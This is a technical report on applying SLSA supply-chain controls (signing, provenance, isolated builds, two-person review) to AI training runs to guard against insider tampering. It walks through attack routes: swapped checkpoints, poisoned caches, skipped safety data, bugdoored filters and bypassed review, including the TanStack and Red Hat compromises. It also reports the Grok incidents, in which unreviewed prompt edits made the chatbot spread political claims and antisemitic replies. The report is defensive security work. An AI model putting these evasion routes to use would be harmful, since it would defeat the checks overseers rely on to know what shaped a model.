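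A lab may not want to publish a chain that reveals its datasets and methods. SLSA therefore provides a shorter attestation called a verification summary. A verifier examines the full records in private, then signs a statement with the file's digest, the policy it applied, the result and the levels it confirmed. The verifier can also include a count of the dependencies at each level, so that outsiders can see whether a high rating for the last step extends to earlier ones. Without that count, the verifier makes no claim about dependencies. Anyone who relies on the summary has to trust its signer, so a summary signed by the lab itself is no stronger as evidence than an unverified statement from the lab.

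Sharif has proposed a chain of signed records that continues past the model's release. Each stage, from the training data to the model's individual answers, would have a record that refers to the previous one. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard.

### What a signature adds and leaves out

Most tools that developers now use for models produce signatures without build provenance. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes claims about integrity, provenance and other properties. For checkpoint C, an integrity claim would be that the checkpoint has digest 7c1e…. A provenance claim would add that a particular process made it from particular inputs, and a property claim might give its score on a safety test. The signature on any of these claims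 shows who made the claim.

A signature on a file with no attached statement conveys only one fact, which the signer and verifier have to agree on in advance. The signature could mean that a company published the file or that the file passed an evaluation. If a lab uses the same key for research previews and approved releases, a valid signature doesn't show which of the two a file is.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a page from the company's model catalogue on which Meta's Llama 3.1 has a badge for signed models. Users can check the signature to confirm that they have the file NVIDIA published, but they can't use it to find out how Meta trained the model or what anyone did to the weights before NVIDIA signed them.

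The timing of the signature therefore matters for insider threats. NVIDIA signs after training, optimization and packaging, just before publication. If an employee of a lab that signs at this stage replaced C with C′ before signing, the lab would put a valid signature on C′. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, and recommends signing as early as possible. It also sees value in another attestation at publication, to show that the model went through the proper release process.

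Chaudhuri and colleagues make a related distinction between the trainer, whose job produces the model, and the publisher, who uploads it. The trainer may not trust the publisher or the company's internal storage. If the training job signs C as soon as it finishes, the release system can check the signature before publishing and reject a model that was swapped in storage after signing.

Signing early still leaves training unprotected. In a blog post on model signing, Google argues that signing during training and checking before every use lets users trust a model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". This is a large assumption for a lab that worries about its own staff. If an insider alters the weights during the run, the training job will sign them anyway.

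### What developers have built and adopted

In April 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues described Google's plan to combine early signing with SLSA provenance for its own models. The provenance would bind each model to the service account that trained it. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Google intended to check all its models against the expected signing keys so that no insider could overwrite the weights undetected.

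Signed provenance would catch an engineer who replaced checkpoint C in storage, because the engineer's account could not produce the training job's signature. It would not stop a researcher from changing what the job trains on, and anyone able to act as the service account could sign the replacement checkpoint C′ directly. Google planned to add details of the training data to the provenance later, so the first version would have shown which account trained a model but less about what the model was trained on.

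Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how a training job can sign without storing a long-lived key. The job proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate, a signed statement that links a public key to that identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, which is meant to help companies notice when an insider signs a release in their name.

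There is less working software for provenance. In October 2023, Google argued that SLSA needed no special extension for machine learning because training is already a build, though describing datasets and pretrained models would take more work. Its demonstration, SLSA for Models, uses GitHub Actions or Google's cloud to train image classifiers on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, and generate provenance for them. Sigstore called the demonstration a proof of concept and the project as a whole experimental.

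The demonstration shows that the SLSA format can describe a trained model, but not that a lab could produce level 3 provenance for a frontier model. Google recommended existing build services for training that doesn't need specialised chips, but training any large language model requires them. Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that high SLSA levels would require custom training services that support these chips and generate the provenance where the person who starts the job can't interfere with it.

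On 4 April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version of OpenSSF's model-signing software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed the software together. It computes digests for all the files in a model, lists them in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model, so verification would detect an attack that altered only the tokenizer. The software works with Sigstore, ordinary key pairs and certificates that companies issue themselves.

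*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents the format as a separate specification, which lets others write compatible tools.

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, shortly before the stable release. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, tested a prototype that automatically signed each model during upload with the uploader's identity, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025). The signature helps users tell Meta's own models from an impostor's, but the uploader may not be the person or job that trained the model.

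The first models IBM signed were Granite 4.0, a family of open language models released in October 2025. IBM signed all the 4.0 checkpoints on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and described the signatures as a way to ensure the models' provenance. That description is too generous in SLSA's terms, because the check described in IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* establishes that an IBM identity vouched for the files but not how IBM made them. Crouse (2025), in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, reported IBM's claim that these were the first models in the world to be both cryptographically signed and certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. NVIDIA was already signing models by then, so IBM's claim to be first can be true only of the combination of signing and certification.

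By July 2026, the OpenSSF group was working on version 2 of its format, which is supposed to hold many attestations about a model in one file, such as an evaluation score or a statement that one model is a quantized version of another. The existing format allows only one statement per file, so a model with a long history could need dozens of extra files. In OpenSSF's interview, Maruseac described a proposal to put each signed statement on its own line, but acknowledged that somebody could delete a line. An insider might remove the result of a failed evaluation, and the remaining signatures would still be valid. A lab can limit the damage by requiring specific favourable statements before release, because deleting one of those can only cause the model to be rejected.

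None of the leading frontier labs appears to have published signatures or build provenance for its main models in 2026. Maruseac had moved to OpenAI by the time of the interview, but he named NVIDIA and Kaggle as adopters. *Safety cases we can check together* observes that frontier releases lack even a published digest, so a model could change from one day to the next without a change of name. It proposes that labs include a digest in the identifier of every version they deploy. An auditor with access to the weights could check the digest, but most users could not, because they reach these models through the lab's servers and never receive the weights.

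## Isolated and hermetic builds applied to training runs

A signed record of a build proves little if somebody could tamper with the build while it ran. At Build level 3 the platform must therefore isolate builds. SLSA breaks isolation down into five guarantees, which must hold even between two builds in the same project:

- A build can't reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
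- Builds that run at the same time can't influence one another, for example by altering each other's memory on a shared machine.
- A build can't leave anything behind that affects later builds, so each one starts in a fresh environment.
- A build can't put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The output must be identical with and without the cache.
- The platform offers no way to influence a running build remotely, unless the provenance records every such interaction as an external parameter.

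A cache stores intermediate results so that later builds don't have to repeat the work. In one of SLSA's examples, an attacker compiles a genuine source file with a setting that makes its login check always succeed. If the cache labels the result only with the source file's digest, later builds pick up the disabled check even though their own source and settings are clean. To prevent this, the platform must label each entry with everything that went into it, and must either let only the control plane write to the cache or require level 3 provenance for every entry.

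### What an isolated build can still let in

These guarantees exclude only influence that the build did not initiate. SLSA level 3 ensures only that "a well-intentioned build runs securely" and does not stop a producer from running a risky one. An approved script may download data that somebody has altered, or send part of its work to a remote service outside the platform's control.

In a lab, that service might be a separately hosted model that scores answers during reinforcement learning, and those scores determine which behaviour the training strengthens. Whoever runs the scoring model could change it partway through the run, which would change what the new model learns. This would not violate any of the five guarantees, because the training job requested the scores.

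A hermetic build would close this gap. Its build steps have no network access, so the scoring model would have to run inside the build environment as a declared input with a known digest. No current SLSA level requires hermetic builds, because they take substantial changes to the platform and to each build. A producer can get isolation by switching to a better platform, but has to rework its own scripts to make them hermetic. A harmful dataset can still enter a hermetic build if somebody declares it, so the lab still has to review its data.

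### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web developers. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespace of the AI company Mistral. The malicious TanStack packages carried cryptographically valid provenance that named the correct repository, workflow and builder. SLSA's analysis of the incident calls these attestations indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages.

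Three of the five guarantees had failed. The attackers ran their own code in the project's pipeline and left altered files in a cache. A later release build used that cache, which brought their code into an environment that should have been fresh. There the code obtained the short-lived credential that authenticates the build and used it to publish the packages. In the notation used earlier, the official process P had produced the unwanted artifact Y, and the record of this was accurate.

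Several press reports described the packages as having valid level 3 attestations. SLSA's maintainers reply that the platform met only level 2. The built-in provenance of npm, the JavaScript package registry, shows that a hosted platform ran the build and authenticated the record. Level 2 does not require the platform to isolate builds from one another or to keep signing credentials away from the build steps.

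The maintainers have an interest in defending their specification, but they did not redefine the levels after the attack. Version 1.2, released more than five months before the attack, already contained the rule against poisoned caches. The confusion could still do harm, because a verifier that had mistakenly listed this builder at level 3 would have accepted the malicious packages at that level.

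Stricter expectations would not have helped either, since every value was as expected. The outcome of the builds did look wrong, because both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. A lab could likewise refuse to release a checkpoint from a training job that did not finish normally.

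SLSA's analysis concludes that level 3 would have blocked the cache poisoning, but that "the trust root moves rather than disappears". At level 2, consumers trust every developer who can influence the pipeline. On GitHub, developers can currently reach level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, and consumers then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow. Similarly, if a lab made researchers launch training through a standard template, it would no longer need to trust each researcher with the process, but it would need to trust the team that maintains the template and the platform's administrators.

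Level 3 also does not address the misconfiguration that let the attackers' code into the pipeline. If hostile code enters an official build by some other route, an isolated platform will still issue accurate provenance for the result. A hermetic build would have made the attack harder, because it would have checked the cached files against declared digests, if it treated them as inputs, and its build steps would have had no network connection through which to publish anything.

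### Why training runs rarely finish undisturbed

A software team that finds a mistake during a build can usually fix it and start again. Training is too expensive to restart, so many training libraries let engineers load new data or code into a job that is already running. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite this as one reason training has more entry points than an ordinary build. They add that training often consists of improvised steps that aren't recorded in a central configuration, and that it may span several systems.

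Hardware failures make interruptions routine. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on an earlier generation of models, counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining, more than eight a day. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about 78% of them because of confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The other 47 were planned and included automated maintenance and operators' changes to the configuration or datasets.

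*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, shows the same pattern in more recent counts from a 504-GPU cluster used to train a 102-billion-parameter model in late 2025. Operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days, and multi-machine jobs started 224 times in 73 days. The system could retry failed jobs automatically, typically after 11 minutes.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people at the company stopped jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, accounting for 17.3% of all recorded incidents. The figure covers 778,135 jobs, so at most about one in 81 was restarted for this reason, but large jobs can be interrupted much more often. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days, partly because of infrastructure faults and partly because engineers adjusted the training.

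None of these figures measures how often somebody changed what a model was learning. ByteDance holds some code changes back until the next failure and applies them during the restart, so a restart caused by a broken machine may also introduce new code. A lab that wants to know what shaped its model has to record the changes themselves, whatever caused the restart.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team on six open language models, draws a useful distinction between automatic restarts, which it treats as routine, and "interventions", which are deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code. The distinction is imperfect because automatic actions can also affect the result. During training of the largest model, a monitor checked the training loss (a measure of the model's errors) every 30 minutes and returned the run to an earlier checkpoint after a severe spike. Somebody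 had to choose the monitor's thresholds, and those thresholds helped determine which stretches of training ended up in the final model.

Interventions no longer have to come from people. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi et al., 2026) describes a system in which AI agents supervise reinforcement learning and adjust it while it runs. In one 64-step run lasting about 115 hours, the agents changed the job several times without a restart. Of the six changes the paper presents as representative, four corrected the program that graded the model's answers, and two introduced and then strengthened a limit on how far the model could drift. A count of interruptions would have missed all of these changes, even though a small edit to a grader can change what a model learns to do.

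### The guarantees on a training cluster

The rule on signing keys is the easiest to apply to training runs, because a service outside the training job can sign the provenance. But it conflicts with the convenient practice of letting a job sign its own checkpoints, which places a signing credential next to the researcher's code. The TanStack attackers obtained their credential from the same position. A job's own signature can still protect a checkpoint on its way to storage, but level 3 requires the control plane to sign the provenance with a credential that the job can't reach.

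Keeping simultaneous jobs apart takes more work. SLSA suggests a separate virtual machine for each build, but Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that specialised training hardware makes this kind of isolation harder. A large run can have whole machines to itself, which stops other jobs from altering its memory, but it will usually still share storage and a network with them. A sensible first step is to set storage permissions so that only the job that owns a checkpoint can write to it.

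Within one training run, the machines have to influence one another, and SLSA treats all the machines in a distributed build as a single environment. Each machine computes an update to the weights from its share of the data, and the run combines these updates. Wan and colleagues note that one corrupted update can contaminate the weights on every machine. They are discussing faulty chips, but an insider who controlled one machine could corrupt the weights in the same way. On a cluster like Lablup's, with 63 machines, the whole run would be only as isolated as its least protected machine.

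The platform's boundary can also be hard to draw. SLSA applies its requirements to every system that supplies information for the provenance. Five organisations shared a monitoring pipeline on Lablup's cluster, and the K2 Team's system copies finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. If a lab's provenance relied on services like these, those services would have to meet the level 3 requirements too, and verifiers would have to trust the people who run them.

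A training run can keep its earlier progress after a restart and still use a fresh environment if each restart uses clean machines and the progress enters only as a saved file, whose digest the platform checks and lists as a dependency. Every stretch between restarts then becomes a build with its own provenance. For Llama 3, 466 interruptions in 54 days would have produced 467 linked records, which software could easily check.

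Clean restarts may be slower. ByteDance applies certain code changes inside the existing environment to avoid rebuilding it, and Wan and colleagues measured recovery up to 11 times faster this way. They achieved a similar gain after machine failures by keeping spare machines ready. Spare machines fit SLSA's guarantee better because they can be kept clean until a run needs them.

The saved checkpoint is also the closest counterpart to TanStack's poisoned cache. A restarted job loads it to avoid repeating days or weeks of computation, and does not recompute anything to check it. SLSA's test for caches, that the output be identical with and without the cache, is of little use here because repeating the training may give slightly different weights even without tampering. The lab instead has to require provenance for each checkpoint before a job loads it, and for cleaned datasets and compiled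 code that several jobs reuse.

### Recording a change to a running job

SLSA's fifth guarantee allows people to influence a running build as long as the provenance lists what they did. The verifier treats each entry like any other external parameter and rejects those it does not recognise. An engineer's intervention can therefore be legitimate only if the lab has configured the verifier to recognise it.

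What the record has to contain depends on the kind of change. Tang and colleagues describe the state of a run as (θ, z, c). Here θ stands for the weights, c for the configuration, and z for everything else that the run carries forward, such as its position in the training data. A change δ made without stopping the run gives the new state

(θ, z, c ⊕ δ),

where ⊕ means that the run applies the change to its configuration. If the engineer restarts from a saved state b, the result is

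(θ_b, z_b, c ⊕ δ).

For a live change, the provenance must record δ and the step at which it took effect. For a restart, it must also record a digest of the saved state that covers z_b as well as the weights. Otherwise an insider could change the saved position in the data without changing the weights, so that the resumed run skips the examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Suppose the lab fine-tunes checkpoint B again, in a run of 6,000 steps that saves its state every 250 steps. The platform provides one interface for changing the job, and the control plane adds an entry to the external parameters each time somebody uses it. The verifier expects every change to come from the `main` branch of the official repository, where two people have to approve it. Three interventions take place:

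| Step | Intervention | Entry in the provenance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | An engineer lowers the learning rate without stopping the run | Official repository, `main`, revision 5e07… | Matches expectations |
| 3,100 | An engineer corrects the grading program and restarts from step 3,000 | Official repository, `main`, revision 88b3…; digest of the state saved at step 3,000 | Matches expectations |
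| 4,400 | A researcher adds a dataset without stopping the run | Private copy of the repository, revision c2d6…; dataset digest f19a… | Verification fails |

The verifier only needs a rule about where changes may come from. Reviewers judge the content of each change when an engineer proposes it, so the rule doesn't have to specify in advance that the learning rate will fall at step 1,200. The training settings in `finetune.yaml` already work this way.

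If the lab runs this check only at the end, it discovers the unapproved dataset after running all 6,000 steps. The last state saved before the dataset arrived is from step 4,250. If the platform had issued provenance for that state, the lab could resume from it, but would have to repeat 1,750 steps, or 29% of the run. A training platform should therefore check that each change is approved before applying it, and the verifier should check the complete list again before release.

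Reviewers could probably keep up with the requests, since Meta's 47 planned interruptions come to less than one a day, even if every one involved a change that needed approval. Some decisions can't wait for a second person, such as what to do about a loss spike in the middle of the night. The lab could approve a safe range of small learning-rate cuts in advance. It should be more careful about letting engineers skip batches of data, another common response to spikes, because somebody could choose to skip the safety examples.

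The lab also has to decide which changes are too trivial to record. SLSA allows platforms, after careful analysis, to leave out parameters that don't affect the output, such as a job's priority. A change in the number of machines may be worth recording even if it seems trivial. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a move from 32 machines to 16 about halfway through training and reports a shift in one of the model's loss measures alongside the move, even though the effective batch size stayed the same. Recording such changes takes almost no effort and could save an investigator a lot of time.

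This scheme's weak point is that changes may bypass the platform's interface. An approved training script could read a control file at every step and apply the settings it finds there. SLSA considers external parameters complete only if outsiders have no other way to influence the build, so each edit to that file would seem to need its own entry. But SLSA's isolation rules permit influence that the build itself requests, and a platform may not be able to tell a control file from other data the job reads. The lab would have to forbid such files when it reviews the training code, or restrict what the job can read.

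Tang and colleagues use a control file of this kind for live changes, and their system rejects live changes that modify anything else. The system also records each change, the step at which it took effect, and the chain of checkpoints behind the current run. This is nearly all the information provenance would need. But the AI agent that approves and applies the changes also keeps the record, so in SLSA's terms the record comes from a tenant. To meet level 3, the control plane would have to observe the changes and write the entries itself.

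### Hermetic training in stages

An execution sandbox, as Chaudhuri and colleagues call it, is the most reliable way to exclude hidden inputs. Each job has a manifest listing its inputs and outputs, and the sandbox blocks access to everything else and records what the job reads and writes. They consider this ideal, but it works only if the organisation makes every team use it.

A lab can make the task more manageable by dividing training into stages. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 7.05 trillion tokens (units of text), then changed the mixture of data and trained on another 8.05 trillion. A single hermetic build would have required the team to settle the second mixture before the run began. The team could instead have treated the stages as two builds, each with its own manifest, and included the last checkpoint of the first stage among the inputs to the second.

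Dividing a training run into stages also helps with human ratings, which do not exist when training starts. The lab can collect a batch of ratings for one checkpoint, freeze it, record its digest and declare it as an input to the next stage. Data that changes continuously, such as search logs, would need a similar snapshot.

Some reinforcement learning is harder to isolate. In *K2-Horizon*, models learned by acting in environments that included search engines and simulated users. A live search engine has no digest, and its results change from day to day. A frozen collection of web pages would solve that problem, but the model would get less practice with the live web.

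The steps after training are much better suited to hermetic builds. Quantization needs a checkpoint and some conversion code, but no network access. The K2 Team merged several specialised versions of its largest model by combining their weights, which took only a few minutes. A merge like this is easy to isolate, but it can introduce a checkpoint from outside the approved process just as quickly. The manifest should therefore list every version merged, and each should have its own provenance.

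How well a guarantee transfers to a training run depends mainly on how long the run lasts and whether anyone needs to change it partway through. Fine-tuning can also take a long time. Post-training of the largest K2 model took 13.3 days, and one of the runs that Tang and colleagues supervised lasted 14.7 days and recovered from 11 failures. Runs like these belong with pretraining in the table.

| Guarantee | Pretraining and other long runs | Short fine-tuning, quantization and packaging |
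|---|---|---|
| Signing key out of the job's reach | **Transfers now:** a separate service signs | **Transfers now:** the same service signs |
| No influence between simultaneous jobs | **Transfers with changes:** jobs need separate machines and strict storage permissions | **Transfers now:** the job can have a machine or small group of machines to itself |
| Fresh environment each time | **Transfers with changes:** restarts use clean machines and load only verified saved states | **Transfers now:** a failed job can start again from the beginning |
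| No poisoned caches | **Transfers with changes:** every reused checkpoint, dataset and compiled file needs provenance | **Transfers now:** the job can run without a cache |
| No unrecorded remote influence | **Transfers with changes:** all interventions go through an interface that the control plane records | **Transfers now:** the platform can forbid changes to a running job |
| Hermetic build | **Impractical** for a whole run with live inputs or changing data; individual stages with fixed inputs may be feasible | **Transfers with changes:** the job must declare all its inputs and run without outside network access |

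## Two-person review of code, data and configuration

Isolation and accurate records don't help if an insider can change the official configuration alone. The check on changes to a running job therefore relied on two people having approved every change to the `main` branch. SLSA Source level 4 sets out the requirements for this approval.

### The rules of Source level 4

At this level, two or more trusted persons must agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Either one trusted person uploads the change and another approves it, or two trusted reviewers approve a change that somebody else uploaded. For example, a new reward function proposed by a contractor without trusted status needs approval from two trusted employees, while one proposed by a trusted employee needs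 approval from only one other.

An approval counts only if it was given to the final version of a change. If an engineer proposes a lower learning rate, gets a colleague's approval and then adds a dataset to the same proposal, the colleague has to review the proposal again before it can enter `main`.

An approval also applies to only one context, such as one branch of one repository. A lab might keep dangerous requests with compliant answers to train a filter that recognises them. Two people can properly approve that dataset for the filter, but copying it into the release model's configuration needs a new review. SLSA makes an exception for well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch.

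Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. SLSA requires the source control system to display plain-text changes in readable form, but only recommends a readable interpretation for other files. Its example of an unreviewable change is an image containing a malicious message, which the reviewer sees only as altered binary data. A plain-text configuration can cause the same problem if it identifies its dataset by digest, because a reviewer may see e603… change to f19a… and learn nothing about the data.

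Finally, an organisation may permanently exempt a trusted robot from review. SLSA defines a trusted robot as automation that the organisation has authorised to act in explicitly defined contexts, and whose identity and code no single person can influence. Its examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates. However, SLSA's threat catalogue recommends two-person review even for changes made by robots, because an attacker could take over a robot's account. It also warns that someone who controls both a personal account and a robot with review rights can supply both approvals.

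Exempting some file types from review is also risky. In one of the catalogue's examples, a producer exempts documentation, defined as files ending in `.md`, and an attacker submits a malicious program called `help.md`. A lab with that exemption might also let through unreviewed changes to a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, if it keeps the prompt in a `.md` file.

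An insider could also exploit the fact that reviewers usually see only the combined effect of a proposal's commits (the individual saved steps of a change). The insider could add a harmful dataset in commit X and remove it in commit Y, so that the proposal appears to change nothing. An ordinary merge makes both commits part of the history of `main`. Since SLSA lets a verifier accept any revision reachable from the expected branch, the insider could then start the official training job from X and get provenance that passes verification. The lab can prevent this by having the system combine each approved proposal into a single new commit, so that X never enters the branch's history.

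### Switching review off and on again

If a repository administrator turns off the review rule, pushes a change alone and turns the rule back on, the rule's continuity restarts at a later revision. From Source level 2, the system must also record each update to the branch, including the time, the person and the new revision. Suppose the review rule has applied since revision 1, and an administrator turns it off to push revision 58:

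| Revision | Who agreed to it | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | Two trusted persons | Review in force since revision 1 |
| 58 | The administrator alone | No review in force |
| 59 | Two trusted persons | Review in force since revision 59 |

A verifier that requires level 4 would reject a training run from revision 58. Revision 59 is more dangerous because it still contains the administrator's change but can apparently receive level 4 again. SLSA's claims don't cover revisions made before a control's current starting point, and its summary attestation doesn't have to include that starting point. Including the length of continuity is on SLSA's list of future ideas. The summary format's list of permitted values stops at Source level 3, presumably by oversight.

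A lab should therefore look up the starting revision in the detailed source provenance. If that revision has moved from 1 to 59, two people should review every change since revision 57 before anyone trains from the branch.

The administrator might also try to delete the evidence. SLSA forbids rewriting a branch's history but lets organisations remove content for legal or privacy reasons, and it exempts these removals from the continuity rule. The organisation may keep its log of removals private. SLSA recommends, but does not require, that an administrator get another trusted person's agreement for each removal. A lab that wants to catch its own administrators should make this agreement mandatory and keep a copy of the log where they can't edit it.

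### Why two approvals need independent reviewers

The records show that two people approved a change, but not how carefully they read it or whether they were working together. SLSA does not currently address collusion between trusted people, approval without reading, or a "bugdoor", a harmful change that looks benign. In a lab, a bugdoor might be a data filter with one comparison reversed, so it keeps examples of the model helping to build weapons and discards the refusals. A reviewer could easily miss this, and the author could call it a mistake if someone found it later.

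An earlier SLSA draft, *Source integrity threats*, called "two trusted persons" a proxy. The current catalogue says review policies aim to ensure that approved changes match the producer's intention. Two approvals are good evidence of a match only if each reviewer would have objected to a bad change regardless of what the other did.

Suppose each reviewer lets a bad change through 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Suppose instead that they have the same superior, who wants the change approved, and this pressure raises each reviewer's failure rate to 60%. Even if they otherwise decide independently, both fail 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. If each also relies on the other to have read the change carefully, both fail even more often.

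More generally, if each reviewer fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Each reviewer's failure rate | Independent (ρ = 0) | Partly linked (ρ = 0.5) | Always fail together (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 60% | 36% | 48% | 60% |

In the last column, the second reviewer adds no protection.

A lab that estimates its risk from average failure rates can underestimate it when reviewers are pressured only occasionally. If the superior interferes with one bad change in ten, each reviewer's average failure rate is 15%, and multiplying the two rates gives a 2.25% chance that both fail. The true figure is 4.5%, twice as high, because the pressure affects both reviewers on the same changes.

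These figures assume two reviewers in addition to the author. SLSA requires only one when the author is a trusted person, which raises a malicious employee's chance of success from 1% to 10%. The employee may also get to try again if rejected changes look like honest mistakes. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 88% with one reviewer and 18% with two independent reviewers.

A lab should therefore require two reviewers besides the author for its most important files, and choose them from teams with different managers. An executive above both managers could still influence both reviews. Adding more reviewers helps less when they are under common pressure. A third reviewer cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% when reviewers are independent, but only from 36% to 21.6% under the superior's pressure. SLSA likewise notes that stricter review has diminishing returns against collusion.

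### What reviewers can read

Much of what shapes a model's goals is ordinary text, including the training code, the program that grades answers, the instructions for human raters and the system prompt, so reviewers can read every changed line. SLSA's example controls include naming experts for each part of a repository and requiring their approval for changes to it. For a grading program, this would work better than approval by any available colleague.

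Datasets are too large to review this way. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider it expensive or even infeasible for people to review training data with high confidence after every transformation. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in total. A person reading 250 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 500,000 years to read them all.

Reading a random sample helps only if the harmful examples are fairly common. If an insider hides 100 harmful examples among a million, a sample of 1,000 has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance. The reviewer would also have to recognise the example as harmful. A small fine-tuning set is much easier to check. One person spending two minutes on each example could read 5,000 in about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work.

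For larger datasets, the lab can review the process that produced the data. If two people approve the code that selects, filters and rewrites the examples, and an isolated platform runs it, the resulting dataset has its own provenance. The raw data remains a risk. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that attackers may poison data before a lab collects it and that human labellers may deliberately mislabel it. A lab could give some examples to two labellers who don't know each other's answers and investigate when they disagree.

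Reviewers can't judge a checkpoint by reading its weights either, so they have to rely on its provenance and evaluation results. This also applies to a reward model, a separate neural network that scores answers during training. The table lists what a lab could show its reviewers.

| What shapes the released model | What an ordinary review shows | What the lab should add |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Every changed line | Test results and approval from an expert in that part of the code |
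| Reward definition | The grading program or raters' instructions, but only a digest of any reward model | The scores that the old and new versions give the same answers |
| Dataset | Often only a name or digest | Provenance, the code that produced it, and samples of what was added and removed |
| Starting checkpoint | A digest | Provenance and signed evaluation results |
| System prompt | The edited file | The complete prompt as the model will receive it |
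| Release settings | Approved digests, the verifier's expectations, thresholds for safety filters | A list of the files and requests that would newly pass |

Release settings deserve as much care as the training code, because adding one builder or branch to the verifier's expectations could let through a model that nobody reviewed.

SLSA grew out of Google's practices, but even Google does not require prior human review for everything. Most of its source code needs approval from at least one engineer besides the author. But in a document last updated in May 2024, Google says "iterative development of machine learning code" is poorly suited to human review before deployment. It uses alternative controls that "compensate for human review" but does not name them.

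The exception is understandable, since a researcher may change an experiment many times a day and discard most of the results. A lab could let researchers run unreviewed experiments and require two approvals only for configurations that may lead to a release. The verifier would then have to check where each starting checkpoint came from, because otherwise a reviewed release run could start from a model produced by an unreviewed experiment.

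### The Grok prompt incidents

A system prompt is short enough to review in full, yet employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok without approval in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, that Musk was not involved, and that the company had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out.

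Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should" because xAI kept the prompts open to users. That openness helped only after the instruction had gone live. An enforced rule requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the employee from making the change alone.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement, which called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said somebody had circumvented its existing code review process for prompt changes.

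xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to incidents that automated systems missed. Only the second of these would prevent an unauthorised change. The other two make it easier to notice one.

As VentureBeat noted, xAI did not say who was responsible or how the change got past the approval process. The review rule may have been a policy that no system enforced, in which case a technical control would be enough. If instead somebody had the rights to override the rule, xAI would also have to restrict who can switch that control off.

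None of the checks on model weights would have caught either change, because a new prompt can change how even a perfectly attested checkpoint behaves without changing the weights or their digest. To cover prompts, a lab would have to treat them as artifacts too and have the serving system reject any prompt whose digest lacks two approvals.

A third incident, in July, shows why reviewers need to see the complete prompt. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler after an update to what xAI called an upstream code path. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said the update had unexpectedly added deprecated instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The update was live for 16 hours. xAI did not call it unauthorised, so it may have gone through the normal process. A reviewer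 who saw only the changed code could easily have missed its effect on the instructions the model received.

Publishing the prompts did not fully solve the problem either. The software developer Simon Willison observed that the instruction about political correctness was missing from the history of the repository where xAI published its prompts. xAI updated the repository by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. That would help, but outsiders would still have to trust xAI that the published prompts were the ones in use.

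In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers also asked which of the promised checks and measures the company had enacted after May.

### A release that skipped the reviewed branch

In May and June 2026, attackers bypassed code review at Red Hat by avoiding the branch that review protected. They had taken over an employee's GitHub account through a malicious VS Code extension, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). They used the account to push unauthorised commits and publish malicious versions of 32 packages. The employee was apparently a victim, but a malicious employee with the same access could have carried out the same attack.

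*Miasma* (2026), an analysis by the security company Wiz, describes how the attackers pushed commits with no connection to the repositories' existing history to newly named branches. These commits contained a small workflow that ran after a push to any branch. It requested an identity token from GitHub that could authorise publication to npm, then ran the attackers' program. The published packages carried valid SLSA provenance and together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week.

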